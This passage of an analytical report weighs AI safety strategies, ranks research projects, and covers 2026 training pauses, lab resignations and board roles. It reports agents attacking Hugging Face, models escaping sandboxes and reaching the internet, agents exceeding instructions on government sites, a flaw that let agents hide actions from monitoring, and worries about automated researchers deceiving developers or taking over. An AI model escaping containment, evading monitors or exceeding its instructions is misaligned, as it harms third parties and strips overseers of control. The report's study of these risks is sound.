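Researchers who work closely together may also make the same mistakes. Natural language processing researchers complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability keep rediscovering old methods because they ignore mainstream conferences. Another group of critics compares research on scheming AI to studies of ape language about fifty years ago, when researchers who hoped to find language read too much into the animals' behaviour. These critics accept that scheming could be a serious risk, but they object that a small,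 tightly connected group writes most of the papers and already expects to find it. Reviewers from outside that group would bring useful suspicion without needing to be hostile.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the field also needs ordinary members of the public. In a survey from about 2024, 17 prominent safety experts most often criticised the community for overly theoretical arguments and insularity. One of them, Daniel Filan, remarked that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong". (Transformer's own main funder is Coefficient Giving, so even this criticism of the field comes partly from within it.)

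Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, thinks that safety advocates should ally with people worried about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He argues that Congress will pass some kind of AI law and that the groups that organise will decide what it contains. A political network backed by AI executives and investors has reported raising more than $75 million, and McCoy doubts that safety advocates can match the industry's money and influence without allies. The commentator Anton Leicht thinks a popular movement might drop extinction risk, the one issue he believes should be central. He also fears that a badly run movement would waste the field's two main assets, the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation.

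McCoy and Leicht could both be right. Suppose a narrow campaign has a 10 percent chance of passing a law that deals with extinction, while a broad one has a 40 percent chance of passing some AI law. For someone who cares only about extinction, the broad campaign is better if a law it passes has more than a 25 percent chance of dealing with extinction. In a 2025 poll that Transformer cites, existential risk came last among worries about AI in every demographic group. This supports both McCoy's claim that advocates need allies and Leicht's fear that those allies would bargain away measures against extinction.

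### Which approach has worked

Nobody has good evidence that either cooperation or confrontation makes AI safer. Akshyae Singh, who trains people to make videos about AI safety, wants the movement to include more kinds of people, but the publication Transformer concedes there is no hard data that this would make regulation easier to pass. A protest against the AI race in San Francisco in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

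The best figures on open campaigning come from the campaigners themselves. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, reports that his organisation, ControlAI, briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in a little over a year, reaching them mainly through cold emails, and that 112 supported its campaign on superintelligence and extinction. This is good evidence against the claim that politicians would never listen to talk of extinction. But signing up to a campaign is a much smaller commitment for a politician than voting for a law, and some of the 112 may have been sympathetic already.

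Confrontation can also turn violent. In April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted in the public chat of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer argues that organised politics gives angry people a safer outlet, and points out that decades of climate activism have not led to a comparable rise in attacks on oil executives. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because the climate movement rarely tells people that a handful of named executives may soon kill everyone.

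A movement can also achieve its goal and regret the result. In his talk on third-wave AI safety, Ngo claimed that environmentalists caused climate change by blocking nuclear power, though he told his audience to discount his more provocative claims somewhat. Noosphere89 replied that oil, gas and coal companies were already causing it. Even so, a campaign can succeed in blocking a cleaner source of energy and leave the air dirtier as a result.

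Cooperation has a mixed record too. Safety researchers who joined AI companies gained access to powerful models, but they helped to build them. The training halts of 2026 followed incidents inside the companies, so it is hard to credit either friendly advisers or protesters for them. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is a more promising example. METR needed OpenAI's cooperation to see the records, but it checked the company's account and came to a different view of the agents' motives.

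## Framings that start from society, and how they rank the same projects

METR published what it learned about the Hugging Face attack, so other companies can check their own tests for the same problem. An equally thorough investigation shared only with OpenAI would have helped far fewer people. Some writers think research planning should start by asking who will use the results and what for, and only then ask whether a project counts as safety work.

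Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, argued that the technical agenda for AI safety was inadequate and that only a "sociotechnical" approach, which considers AI systems together with the people and institutions around them, could limit the dangers. Others have since developed more specific ways to plan with this approach.

### Safer, slower and who uses the result

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argued in 2024 that no technical advance is safe in itself, because its effect depends on who uses it. A coding assistant that reliably obeys its users will also obey a user who is building dangerous AI, and one that always tells the truth will give that user correct answers. One of Critch's readers added that a dictator could use an obedient AI to enforce his rule.

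Critch also separates "safer" from "slower". He thinks safety research, a safer world and slower AI progress often don't go together, although people often picture them at one end of a single scale, with capabilities research, a more dangerous world and faster progress at the other. A more obedient coding assistant, for example, speeds up AI because the company's own programmers start using it almost at once. Faster progress can also make people safer, such as when waiting would let a dangerous overhang build up. Critch was pleased that OpenAI released GPT-4 so quickly, since this helped the public come to grips with AI, though he admitted he might be wrong.

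If he is right, the test s > r × t is incomplete, because it counts lost time as the only harm from safety research. A method that caused no loss of time but helped a dictator would pass, unless someone subtracted the dictator's gains from s.

Critch also warns that large alliances tend to blur words such as "alignment", "safety" and "security", because people join more readily if they think the word covers what they care about. The Safety Conception includes any work that aims to prevent harm from AI, which at least makes the breadth of the alliance explicit, but Critch would still want to know who will use each result.

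One reader objected that research on obedience is very likely to help anyway, but that depends on what people will do with obedient AI. The reader's argument was that if the greatest danger is an AI that nobody can direct, a researcher can reduce it without predicting who the users will be. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that an uncontrolled AI causes a catastrophe, and a separate 5 percent chance that people cause one with an AI they do control. If the research lowers the first figure to 10 percent and raises the second to 12, the total falls from 25 percent to 22. If it raises the second figure to 18 instead, the total rises to 28 and the research has done harm.

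Critch gave a similar answer to someone who proposed aligning AI with human flourishing instead of users' wishes. He liked the aim but said that checking whether such research would help requires a social model, meaning an account of how people, companies and governments will use the research.

However, social models are often poor. Another reader doubted that anyone has a good one for any technology, even in retrospect. Critch may therefore have replaced a forecast about research with an equally difficult forecast about society, and he says he has no trick for making it easy. But the first use of a result is usually easier to predict than its final effects. A funder can find out who will receive a tool and whether its makers will publish it. For example, if researchers publish a demonstration that people can get around the safeguards on Meta's Llama models, governments and customers learn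 that the safeguards are weak, but if they give it only to a disreputable company, they just help that company get around them.

### Safety as a common good

A company may know exactly how people will use its product and still spend too little on making it safe. In the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, David Krueger explains this by calling protection from extinction a common good. Everyone benefits no matter who pays, so each company has a reason to leave the cost to others.

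He imagines someone who can make a billion dollars from a system that has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. With about eight billion people alive, the system would cause 8,000 expected deaths, but that person's chance of dying from it is only one in a million. Many people would take the money. If companies made a million independent decisions like this, extinction would be more likely than not.

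Partial progress on alignment can make the problem worse, which Krueger calls the "ditch of danger". Nobody wants to deploy a badly aligned system, because it isn't useful. As it becomes better aligned, it becomes profitable before it becomes trustworthy, and companies then have a huge incentive to release it. Being careful also means giving up more speed, because a team may take weeks to discuss its results and decide what to do next, while an AI might decide in milliseconds. Krueger expects the speedup from removing people to be much larger than any jump from spare hardware, so he gives little weight to the overhang argument against a pause.

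Full alignment wouldn't be enough either. Powerful AI that obeys its developer gives that developer extreme power. If it instead obeys each user, the result may look more like anarchy, though people might adapt if the change were gradual. Krueger therefore wants more technical work that supports governance, and thinks AI ethics researchers already have much of the expertise for it.

His argument applies best to extinction. Companies bear much of the cost of smaller failures, such as a coding assistant that deletes customers' databases, so they have good commercial reasons to prevent them. A funder can therefore do more good by paying for protection that no company can sell.

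### Dynamism and stasis

Governments usually provide common goods, and some safety advocates have concluded that AI needs firm central control. In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, Helen Toner (2025), a former OpenAI board member, thinks critics should attack this conclusion. Instead, she says, they often call the AI safety community hostile to technology or afraid of risk. She finds neither charge convincing because the people she knows in it are early adopters who like long-shot bets.

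Toner takes a better distinction from *The Future and Its Enemies*, a 1998 book by Virginia Postrel. Dynamism, in Postrel's words, is "a world of constant creation, discovery, and competition". Stasis is an engineered world that values stability and control. Postrel thinks that rules suited to a dynamic society have five characteristics:

1. They let individuals and groups act on their own knowledge.
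2. They apply to simple, general units that people can combine in many ways.
3. They permit commitments that others can understand, believe and enforce.
4. They protect criticism, competition and feedback.
5. They provide a framework within which people can create more specific sets of rules that compete with one another.

A law requiring every developer to publish its safety tests would fit the first and fourth characteristics, because customers and critics could act on what they learned. Requiring a board to approve every new coding assistant before release would be closer to stasis.

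Toner does not think AI safety is inherently stasist, but she objects to several of its habits. She particularly dislikes a paper in which Bostrom compares inventions to balls drawn from an urn. A "black ball" would destroy civilisation, and Bostrom suggests that reliable protection would require constant surveillance of everyone in the world. She also criticises the assumption that fewer leading AI projects would be better, attempts to restrict dangerous technology to a few groups, and the push in 2023 to license the training of the most advanced models. Workshops she helped organise that year concluded that licensing was not feasible, at least at the time. She distrusts plans built around a "theory of victory" because most of those she has heard end with a single project building AGI and put off deciding what happens next.

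She favours policies that spread information and power, including transparency, protection for whistleblowers, independent auditors and open models, though she would want some precautions before anyone released the most advanced models openly. She also supports building defensive technologies, which is Bostrom's differential technological development, but admits she can't easily connect it with any of Postrel's five rules.

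Toner agrees that dynamism is no help if everyone is dead. She argues that human agency is part of dynamism, so a catastrophe that killed or disempowered people would end it, and preventing one has to come first. But preventing it by giving one group permanent control of AI would not count as success. She thinks humanity is probably doomed if black balls exist, and that many inventions are better described as grey, because how dangerous they are depends on the society that receives them.

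This describes well what success would look like, but a government couldn't use it to decide what to do when the two aims conflict. If a licensing law would halve the risk of extinction and leave three companies in charge of AI for decades, Postrel's rules would count against it, but they don't specify by how much. Toner says she doesn't really have solutions. Her framing is most useful for choosing between policies that reduce the risk of catastrophe about equally, where it gives a clear reason to prefer the one that leaves more people free to experiment and object.

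### Preparing society to absorb failures

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, sets out a view similar to Toner's preference for spreading power, but in more detail. They expect AI to change society about as much as electricity or the internet did, over decades. Since nobody can foresee every harm, they want governments to concentrate on resilience, which they define, following two earlier writers, as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". Resilience makes a shock, such as the theft of a powerful model, less likely to hurt anyone, and limits the damage if it does.

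Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into revealing a password. Someone selling shoes and someone stealing passwords may give a model the same request for a persuasive email, so the model can't distinguish between them. If its developer makes it refuse, honest businesses lose a useful tool. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences to be "downstream" of the model, where the attack takes place. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message.

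They still think it is worth training models to refuse harmful requests, because this deters casual offenders. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to one of their earlier essays, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and that the skill lies in deciding where each measure works best. People may disagree little once they discuss particular measures.

Narayanan and Kapoor sort measures for resilience into four groups:

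- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets
- building the capacity to respond, through research on risks, transparency and technical expertise in government
- preparing specific defences, including early warning systems, compulsory incident reports and help for defenders who want to use AI
- spreading power, through open models, competition and several regulators instead of one

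They think the first three groups will help whatever AI becomes. The last group might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they recommend adopting that group cautiously and being ready to change course. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that resilience also matters for risks spread widely through society, not only for possible catastrophes.

They reject nonproliferation, which tries to limit how many people can build or use powerful AI. Many organisations already know how to train capable models, and training keeps getting cheaper, so governments would need ever harsher controls to keep the technology scarce. Scarcity also creates single points of failure. In the 2000s, computer worms spread quickly because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows, and a flaw in a model that everyone relied on could do similar damage.

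The journalist Derek Thompson thinks the economic evidence so far fits their view, but asks what will happen if they are wrong. He suggests that AI may be dangerous enough for governments to block the sale of some products. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They would demand a stronger justification for measures that act on harms nobody has demonstrated, restrict companies instead of the criminals who misuse their products, or bypass normal lawmaking. They also estimate that the models anyone can download are only a few months behind the best, so restrictions delay access by months at most. Even a short delay could be useful, and they accept that testing models before release might give defenders time to prepare.

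Kapoor and Narayanan's best historical evidence comes from software security. For years, programmers have had free tools that find flaws by feeding a program far more unexpected inputs than any person could try. Attackers could use the same tools, but defenders gained more because they had better access to the software. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier changes of this kind were painful, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended now.

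They give a political reason why governments haven't fixed this. Protecting thousands of hospitals and agencies takes legislation, money and cooperation between many bodies, while a president can restrict a few AI companies with one order. Krueger's point about common goods probably explains some of the inaction too, since a company that fixes widely used software protects its rivals at its own expense.

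### Whether ordinary defences would be enough

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) accepts that ordinary safeguards can control weak AI systems, and that they might work indefinitely if AI never advances much further. But the AI Futures Project, which also published the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, expects AI to advance much further. It borrows a joke from computer security that a good password protects people from ordinary criminals but not from Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. Intelligence agencies that face such opponents also have to worry about whether their own staff are secretly working for the other side. The AI Futures Project argues that people who face superintelligent AI will similarly need it to be on their side, because it will get past any defence they build.

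Narayanan and Kapoor answer that they expect organisations to trust AI with important decisions only after it has worked reliably on less important ones, so a system that ignored common sense would fail early. They also regard deception as an engineering problem, and point out that the people checking an AI have an advantage over it because they can look inside it.

Later evidence has weakened the first answer. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and says that this mostly happened without their hospitals' involvement. OpenAI's agents were only taking a test when they attacked Hugging Face, and nobody had decided to trust them with another company's servers. But the incident also supports the case for resilience, because the agents were far from superintelligent and better-defended servers might have stopped them. The second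 answer depends on progress in interpretability, which Narayanan and Kapoor say little about.

The two sides also disagree about how to treat uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show this. They compare it to an asteroid that had about a 2 percent chance of hitting the earth until astronomers measured its path better, and contrast it with nuclear war, where further observation would resolve much less of the uncertainty. The AI Futures Project doubts this distinction, since forecasters disagree wildly about nuclear war too. It adds that in early March 2020 some people dismissed the coronavirus because a pandemic still required unproven assumptions. This is a fair warning against ignoring speculative risks, but it doesn't justify every measure against them. Narayanan and Kapoor's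 first three groups are attractive partly because relatively little is lost if the danger turns out to be imaginary.

### Misuse and misalignment as one problem

Narayanan and Kapoor expect defences against human criminals to also protect people from misaligned AI. Ngo (2024) goes further in *Reframing AGI Threat Models* and suggests dropping the distinction between misuse, where people use AI to do harm, and misalignment, where AI decides to do it. He expects that people who misuse AI agents will simply give them a goal, and that the agents will then behave much as they would if they had chosen it themselves.

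Much of the technical work overlaps. A company that monitors its users for crimes can use many of the same tools to monitor its models. Looking for a model that will suddenly turn against its developer is much like looking for a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted by an attacker. Stopping one AI from sending another a message that makes it misbehave is similar to stopping a person from jailbreaking a model.

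Ngo thinks the group's power matters more for governance. He says governments have probably built most of the worst biological weapons, though people usually discuss these weapons as something terrorists might build with open-source AI. Keeping AI out of terrorists' hands may call for restricting open models, but a hostile government will have powerful AI anyway, so its potential victims may want open models for defence. He proposes the term "misaligned coalition" for any group of people and AI systems that tries to seize power illegitimately, whoever is in charge.

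The Hugging Face attack shows why Ngo's proposal is appealing. OpenAI told its agents to hack, but not to hack Hugging Face, so neither "misuse" nor "misalignment" describes the attack very well. Still, the proposal works better for building defences than for deciding what to do after an attack, when people eventually need to know who started it. Police can arrest a criminal who gave an agent bad instructions, but if the agent ignored good instructions, its developer can retrain it.

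### Ranking five projects

Suppose a funder has enough money for one of five projects:

- **Scalable oversight:** building critic models that help people find mistakes in AI work.
- **Interpretability:** tracing how a model reaches its answers, to look for hidden goals or deception.
- **Dangerous-capability tests:** finding out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power station.
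- **Hardening software:** finding and repairing flaws in programs that hospitals, banks and governments all use.
- **Outside audits with incident reporting:** paying independent experts to inspect AI companies, and collecting reports of failures where others can learn from them.

The table ranks the projects from 1 (highest) to 5 under five framings. The rankings are this report's own application of the framings, not the published views of the people who proposed them. They assume that AI companies compete hard and will quickly use any result that improves their products. This assumption matters most for Critch's column, because he asked readers not to take his argument as a case for or against any research area.

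| Project | Differential progress | Worst-case focus | Critch | Toner | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | 5: improves products and training data | 4: catches hidden errors, but a rare one can still fool the judge | 5: companies turn it into better products at once | 5: mostly strengthens whoever already controls the model | 4: helps people check AI work wherever they use it |
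| Interpretability | 3: large possible safety gain, little proven spillover | 1: might reveal a danger that no test has triggered | 4: helps careful and careless developers alike | 4: outsiders can do it only on open models | 5: useful against deception, but mostly inside AI companies |
| Dangerous-capability tests | 4: little spillover, but finding a danger doesn't remove it | 2: looks for the most harm a model could do | 3: warns the public, but may also give attackers ideas | 3: informs critics, but could lead to licensing | 3: gives defenders time to prepare |
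| Hardening software | 1: a defence with almost no spillover | 5: leaves the model's own behaviour unchanged | 1: protects nearly everyone and is hard to misuse | 2: many groups can do it without central control | 1: reduces harm from any attacker |
| Audits and incident reports | 2: no capability gain, and may delay a risky release | 3: gathers rare failures from many companies | 2: gives outsiders facts to act on, though a good report also helps sales | 1: supports criticism and enforceable promises | 2: lets others prepare for failures seen elsewhere |

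Audits with incident reporting are the safest choice for a funder who can't decide between the framings, because they never rank below third. They also have support from both sides of the argument about superintelligence. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk with three of the people behind *AI 2027*. All of them want independent auditors to evaluate AI systems during training and at the end of it, and want the public to learn of safety incidents quickly. But audits may give everyone false confidence if the auditor sees only the records a company selects.

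Hardening software has the same average rank as audits, 2.0, but its rank varies much more with the framing. It ranks first or second under four framings and last under worst-case focus, because it blocks only one kind of attack and provides no evidence about whether a model would attempt another. That last place is debatable. Halving the damage from a catastrophe lowers the expected loss as much as halving the chance of one, so someone who cares about the worst case might reasonably put hardening near the top.

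Interpretability's rank varies just as much, from first under worst-case focus to last under resilience. People who fear that a model is hiding its intentions will see few substitutes for looking inside it, while those who mainly fear criminals, careless companies or fragile hospitals have better uses for the money. Capability tests stay near the middle because their value depends on what happens next. A test that shows a model can hack power stations is worth a lot if the owners then fix their systems, and much less if the result stays in a company report.

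Averaging the ranks would be a poor way to make the final choice, because three of the five framings start from society and so tend to favour the same projects. If we count those three as one framing, audits move slightly ahead of hardening, and interpretability moves ahead of capability tests.

Scalable oversight can still be valuable even though it ranks fourth or fifth everywhere. Asterisk's contributors all want investment in it, and those who expect superhuman AI soon think that solving alignment will then be extremely important. Its low rank under differential progress is also the least certain in the table, because it depends on how much a research project shortens timelines, which nobody can estimate to within a month. Suppose the field makes 10 units of safety progress a year and hardening adds 2 units with no loss of time. An oversight project that adds 6 units is better than hardening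 if it brings dangerous AI four months closer, but worse if it's five.

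## What each framing implies for companies, funders and researchers

Nobody can measure a project's effect on timelines to within a month, but researchers still have to choose whether to publish and where to work. Funders have to choose whom to pay, and companies have to choose how much research to hand to AI systems and when to stop training them.

### Publishing or keeping quiet

Someone who plans around differential progress should publish a result if sharing it adds more safety progress than is lost by bringing dangerous AI closer. Suppose again that the field makes 10 units of safety progress a year, and that a new result is worth 2 units if everyone can use it and half a unit if its discoverers keep it private. If publishing brings dangerous AI one month closer, the field still gains about 1.2 units, which is more than the half unit it would gain from keeping the result private, so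 they should publish. If publishing brings it three months closer, the field loses half a unit overall, so they should keep the result private. The break-even point is a little under two months.

MIRI's policy was to keep its research results private unless there was a reason to release them. *What just happened?* praises this policy, as well as Janus, a researcher who knew about chain-of-thought prompting more than a year before it became mainstream. The technique gets a language model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Ngo understands that Janus didn't publicise it widely because she was worried about speeding up AI.

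Keeping an idea secret delays progress only until someone else has the same idea. Secrecy is therefore most useful for ideas that few others will have, but people are bad at judging how original their own ideas are. From the start, secrecy also prevents outsiders from correcting mistakes in results they haven't seen, and donors can't tell an institute that is withholding a breakthrough from one that has nothing to show. A suspicious donor should thus dislike secrecy even when she accepts the reason for it.

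One compromise in computer security is to tell the people who can repair a flaw before telling everyone else. In 2026, OpenAI found that attackers could use a bug in Brotli, a common tool for compressing data, to run their own code on other people's systems. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's maintainers released corrected versions and a public record of the flaw after OpenAI disclosed it. This approach suits anyone who asks, as Critch does, who will use a result first. It doesn't help with an idea like chain-of-thought prompting, which no repair can make harmless.

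Kulveit complains that researchers get almost no credit for results they withhold. One suggestion in response is to publish a hash of the idea, a fingerprint that identifies the text without revealing it. Once somebody else has published the idea, the researcher reveals her original text, and the matching hash proves that she had it earlier. A commenter considered this but decided it wasn't worth the trouble, because showing that an idea was good takes a lot of writing and perhaps some experiments. A dishonest researcher could also publish hashes of many guesses and reveal only the one that worked.

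Another commenter preferred to take credit away from people who publish harmful work, since publication leaves evidence. Funders could do both by asking applicants in confidence what they have held back and having an expert read it. Kulveit says his group's funding has improved since the start of 2026, but he doesn't think this changes his argument.

### Joining a company's board

Christiano chose to work from the inside by joining the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company, in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), he puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three. He says that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, but that OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it rose to the occasion.

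He sits on the board's Safety and Security Committee, which has formal authority to demand safety measures and to halt a model's release. One reader pointed out that most of the danger comes from training a model and using it inside the company, both of which happen before release.

Expected-benefit calculations would justify almost any job close to a powerful AI company, because even a tiny reduction in risk looks hugely valuable. That is a good reason not to rely on them here. Suppose his work lowers the first year's risk from 4 percent to 3.96 percent. If a loss of control would kill everyone, that saves about 3 million lives in expectation. But nobody could detect so small a reduction or distinguish it from an equally small increase.

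Ngo objected publicly and gave up his membership of Constellation, an AI safety network. He says Christiano's worldview has had more influence on the network than anyone else's. He wrote that being affiliated with OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and himself, to behave in "low-integrity ways". He saw the appointment as a commitment not to discuss AI companies honestly.

The evidence on that point is mixed. When readers asked, Christiano confirmed that he had signed OpenAI's standard agreement on leaving, which restricted what former staff could say about the company, and that he had never addressed the matter in public. He disputes one published account of what the agreement meant and says he owns no OpenAI shares. On the other hand, a director was willing to write that his own company is not on track, and one reader found the statement starker than his earlier writing.

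Another reader proposed that some thoughtful people join powerful institutions and give up their public voice while others stay independent. This could work, but only if the independent ones don't rely on their friends inside those institutions for reassurance. It also deprives the public of published assessments like Christiano's, which were among the few that both optimists and pessimists used to read.

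### Resigning, refusing and going into politics

Ordinary employees have less influence than a director, but the arguments are similar. Those in favour of joining say many worrying behaviours don't appear in small models, so researchers need access to large ones. They add that if cautious staff leave, the company will replace them with less cautious people. Those against say that most safety work inside a company helps it justify the next model, and that the job will change the employee's opinions more than she changes the company's.

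Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, saying that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that his post had more than 115 million views and that he left before the six months required for any of his shares to vest. His resignation also prompted two current employees to publicly confirm some of his claims (Fortune, 2026). One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads work on alignment science there, added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

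Some people think employees would do more good by staying and refusing harmful work until the company fires them. Firing them would embarrass the company, and the rest of the team would see it, so the company might prefer to negotiate. Critics reply that the company would more likely give these employees harmless jobs with no influence and wait for them to make a mistake. They also note that a refusal is easy to water down and, unlike a resignation, hard for outsiders to verify.

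Refusal is also difficult because the employee has to know which tasks are harmful. One researcher says he was committed to avoiding capabilities work from his first day at OpenAI and succeeded, though he had a relaxed manager and an established reputation. Someone assigned to work on critic models would find it much harder to say where to stop.

Employees can also act together. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reports that 1,224 people at leading AI companies signed a letter saying that society may need the option to buy time, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Acting together protects the signatories, but the endorsements suggest that the letter demanded little of either company by itself.

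One respondent to Ngo argues that all of this pays too much attention to researchers' conduct, because better forum norms won't restrain an industry that attracts civilisation-scale investment, though laws and insurance premiums might. The respondent wants the field to have political and financial branches alongside its intellectual one, with advice from people who have worked on nuclear power, biotechnology, epidemics and financial crises. They admit that industries often capture their regulators, but say that even a flawed regulator has more effect than good conduct on a blog.

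This argument is persuasive about who holds power, but it doesn't remove Ngo's worry, because people who work with money and power are the most exposed to their influence. A funder can take both points seriously by paying for policy staff who hold no shares in AI companies and for research that companies have no commercial reason to fund. Funders could also support people who leave AI companies. Former employees have founded several safety organisations, partly because their experience helps them raise money.

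### Automating alignment research

All of these choices assume that people will still do most of the research. Christiano thinks AI systems could take over AI research entirely within several months to several years. Within six months after that, he says, the field could make more progress in algorithms than it has since 2017, when researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The case for automating alignment research is that AI systems might keep up with that pace, while human safety researchers could not.

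The earlier arithmetic shows what automation has to achieve. Suppose dangerous AI is ten years away at the present speed and the field makes 10 units of safety progress a year, for a total of 100. Suppose also that safety progress is proportional to labour.

| Safety research becomes | Capabilities research becomes | Time left | Total safety progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faster | No faster | 10 years | 100 units |
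| 10 times faster | 10 times faster | 1 year | 100 units |
| 4 times faster | 10 times faster | 1 year | 40 units |
| 4 times faster, with three times the share of AI labour | 10 times faster | 1 year | 120 units |

Speeding up both kinds of research equally gains nothing. The third row is closest to the forecast in *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, and the fourth shows how much a larger share of AI labour could make up. Some safety work also can't go much faster. If a tenth of all safety work needs people working at their normal speed, even infinitely fast AI can't make safety work overall more than ten times faster.

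Ngo objects that making models better at alignment research is extremely similar to making them better at capabilities research. He says that Anthropic has pushed hard towards automation over the past year, and that its defenders justify this with scenarios in which the two skills diverge. He expects the work to speed up AI self-improvement much more than they do. If people had tried to automate alignment research a few years ago, he argues, they would have wanted models with better conceptual reasoning and could easily have invented the reasoning models that companies now sell.

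He also doubts that Anthropic could tell if its automated researchers were deceiving it, because it already uses AI help too widely and haphazardly to keep track. Marks disagrees about the general approach and thinks safety can proceed from one generation of models to the next, provided that, among other things, no generation succeeds in taking over. Ngo replies that a company can meet this condition every time until the last, so it gives no warning. He would rather check whether each generation gains more power for itself than people gain by using it. That test is better in principle, but nobody has a way to measure power either.

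OpenAI tried something easier to check during a pause in training in September 2026, when it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its own research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying the agents found unknown software flaws and misconfigured services, which allowed them to escape their sandboxes and reach the internet. OpenAI then fixed the flaws and misconfigurations.

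Having AI agents search for ways to escape a system is the most reliable kind of automated safety research, because it is clear whether an escape works. An agent could still hide the best route it found, so the exercise can prove that a system is insecure but not that it is secure. The exercise also supports Ngo's objection, because an agent that is good at it is also good at breaking into other people's computers.

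People with different framings would automate different things. Someone following differential progress would start wherever AI helps safety more than capabilities. Someone who distrusts the models would restrict them to work that people can check and keep them away from the systems used to monitor them. Someone who cares most about resilience would have the models repair widely used software, work that is also easy to check.

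### Stopping training

OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models twice in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. In September, another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training again. A Norwegian report, Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, links the second pause to agents that had overstepped their instructions on American government websites, and says OpenAI expects to need more pauses.

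The second pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI resumed training on October 1, after tightening its security and barring internet access, and announced this three weeks later. In the meantime, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

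The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reports that OpenAI now also requires a safety case for any research task in which a model acts as an agent. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This reverses the burden of proof, so before the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, somebody would have had to explain why agents couldn't use the software service to talk to one another. The people who write a safety case usually want it to pass, so its value depends on who reviews it. In November OpenAI gave four outside groups access for assessments meant to complement its safety cases, though thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* argues that this falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

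Anthropic's delay was different because, by its own account, no incident caused it. Amodei (2026) announced it on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company had put off its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge dataset, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The passage quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, gives the reasons as better alignment and better protection against theft of the model. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities to safety and security teams and that more than 100 other employees are moving too. Smaller experiments continue, and Amodei admits they will make up for some of the delay.

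A delay by one company helps the world less than its length suggests. If Anthropic is a month ahead of its nearest rival and waits six weeks, the rival reaches the same level a month after Anthropic would have, so everyone else gains at most a month. If Anthropic is behind, its delay gains no time unless others copy it. Amodei hopes they will, through what he calls a race to the top, in which one company's good practices put pressure on the others. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same. A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI could surpass people, which was a response of sorts but not a matching delay.

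### Whether the pauses were safety decisions

The labels "safety" and "capabilities" fit these decisions badly, because both were safety decisions with commercial benefits. OpenAI's second pause made its research safer and also let the company resume training stronger models. Anthropic's delay protects the public from whoever might steal its model, and it also keeps the model from competitors who might steal it.

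A company that cared only about profit would probably also have stopped to deal with agents that kept escaping, because customers won't buy agents that attack other businesses. It would have had less reason to delay without an incident, so Anthropic's decision to do so is better evidence that it will give something up for safety, while OpenAI's better supports the claim that particular faults got fixed.

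*Same Song, New Ticker* disputes how much Anthropic gave up, pointing out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see training begin. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying a model by more than a month, and it released new products on September 22 and November 9. Its shares, which had begun trading on November 19, rose about 7 percent on the day of the announcement, though index funds also had to buy them at the time. The essay accepts that there was some real delay, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk.

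Anthropic has adopted another rule that depends on the labels. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for capabilities research, though its staff may use it immediately for alignment, safety or security work. *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company itself decides which projects count as which. The history of RLHF shows why this matters, since Anthropic's researchers presented their first general assistant as alignment research.

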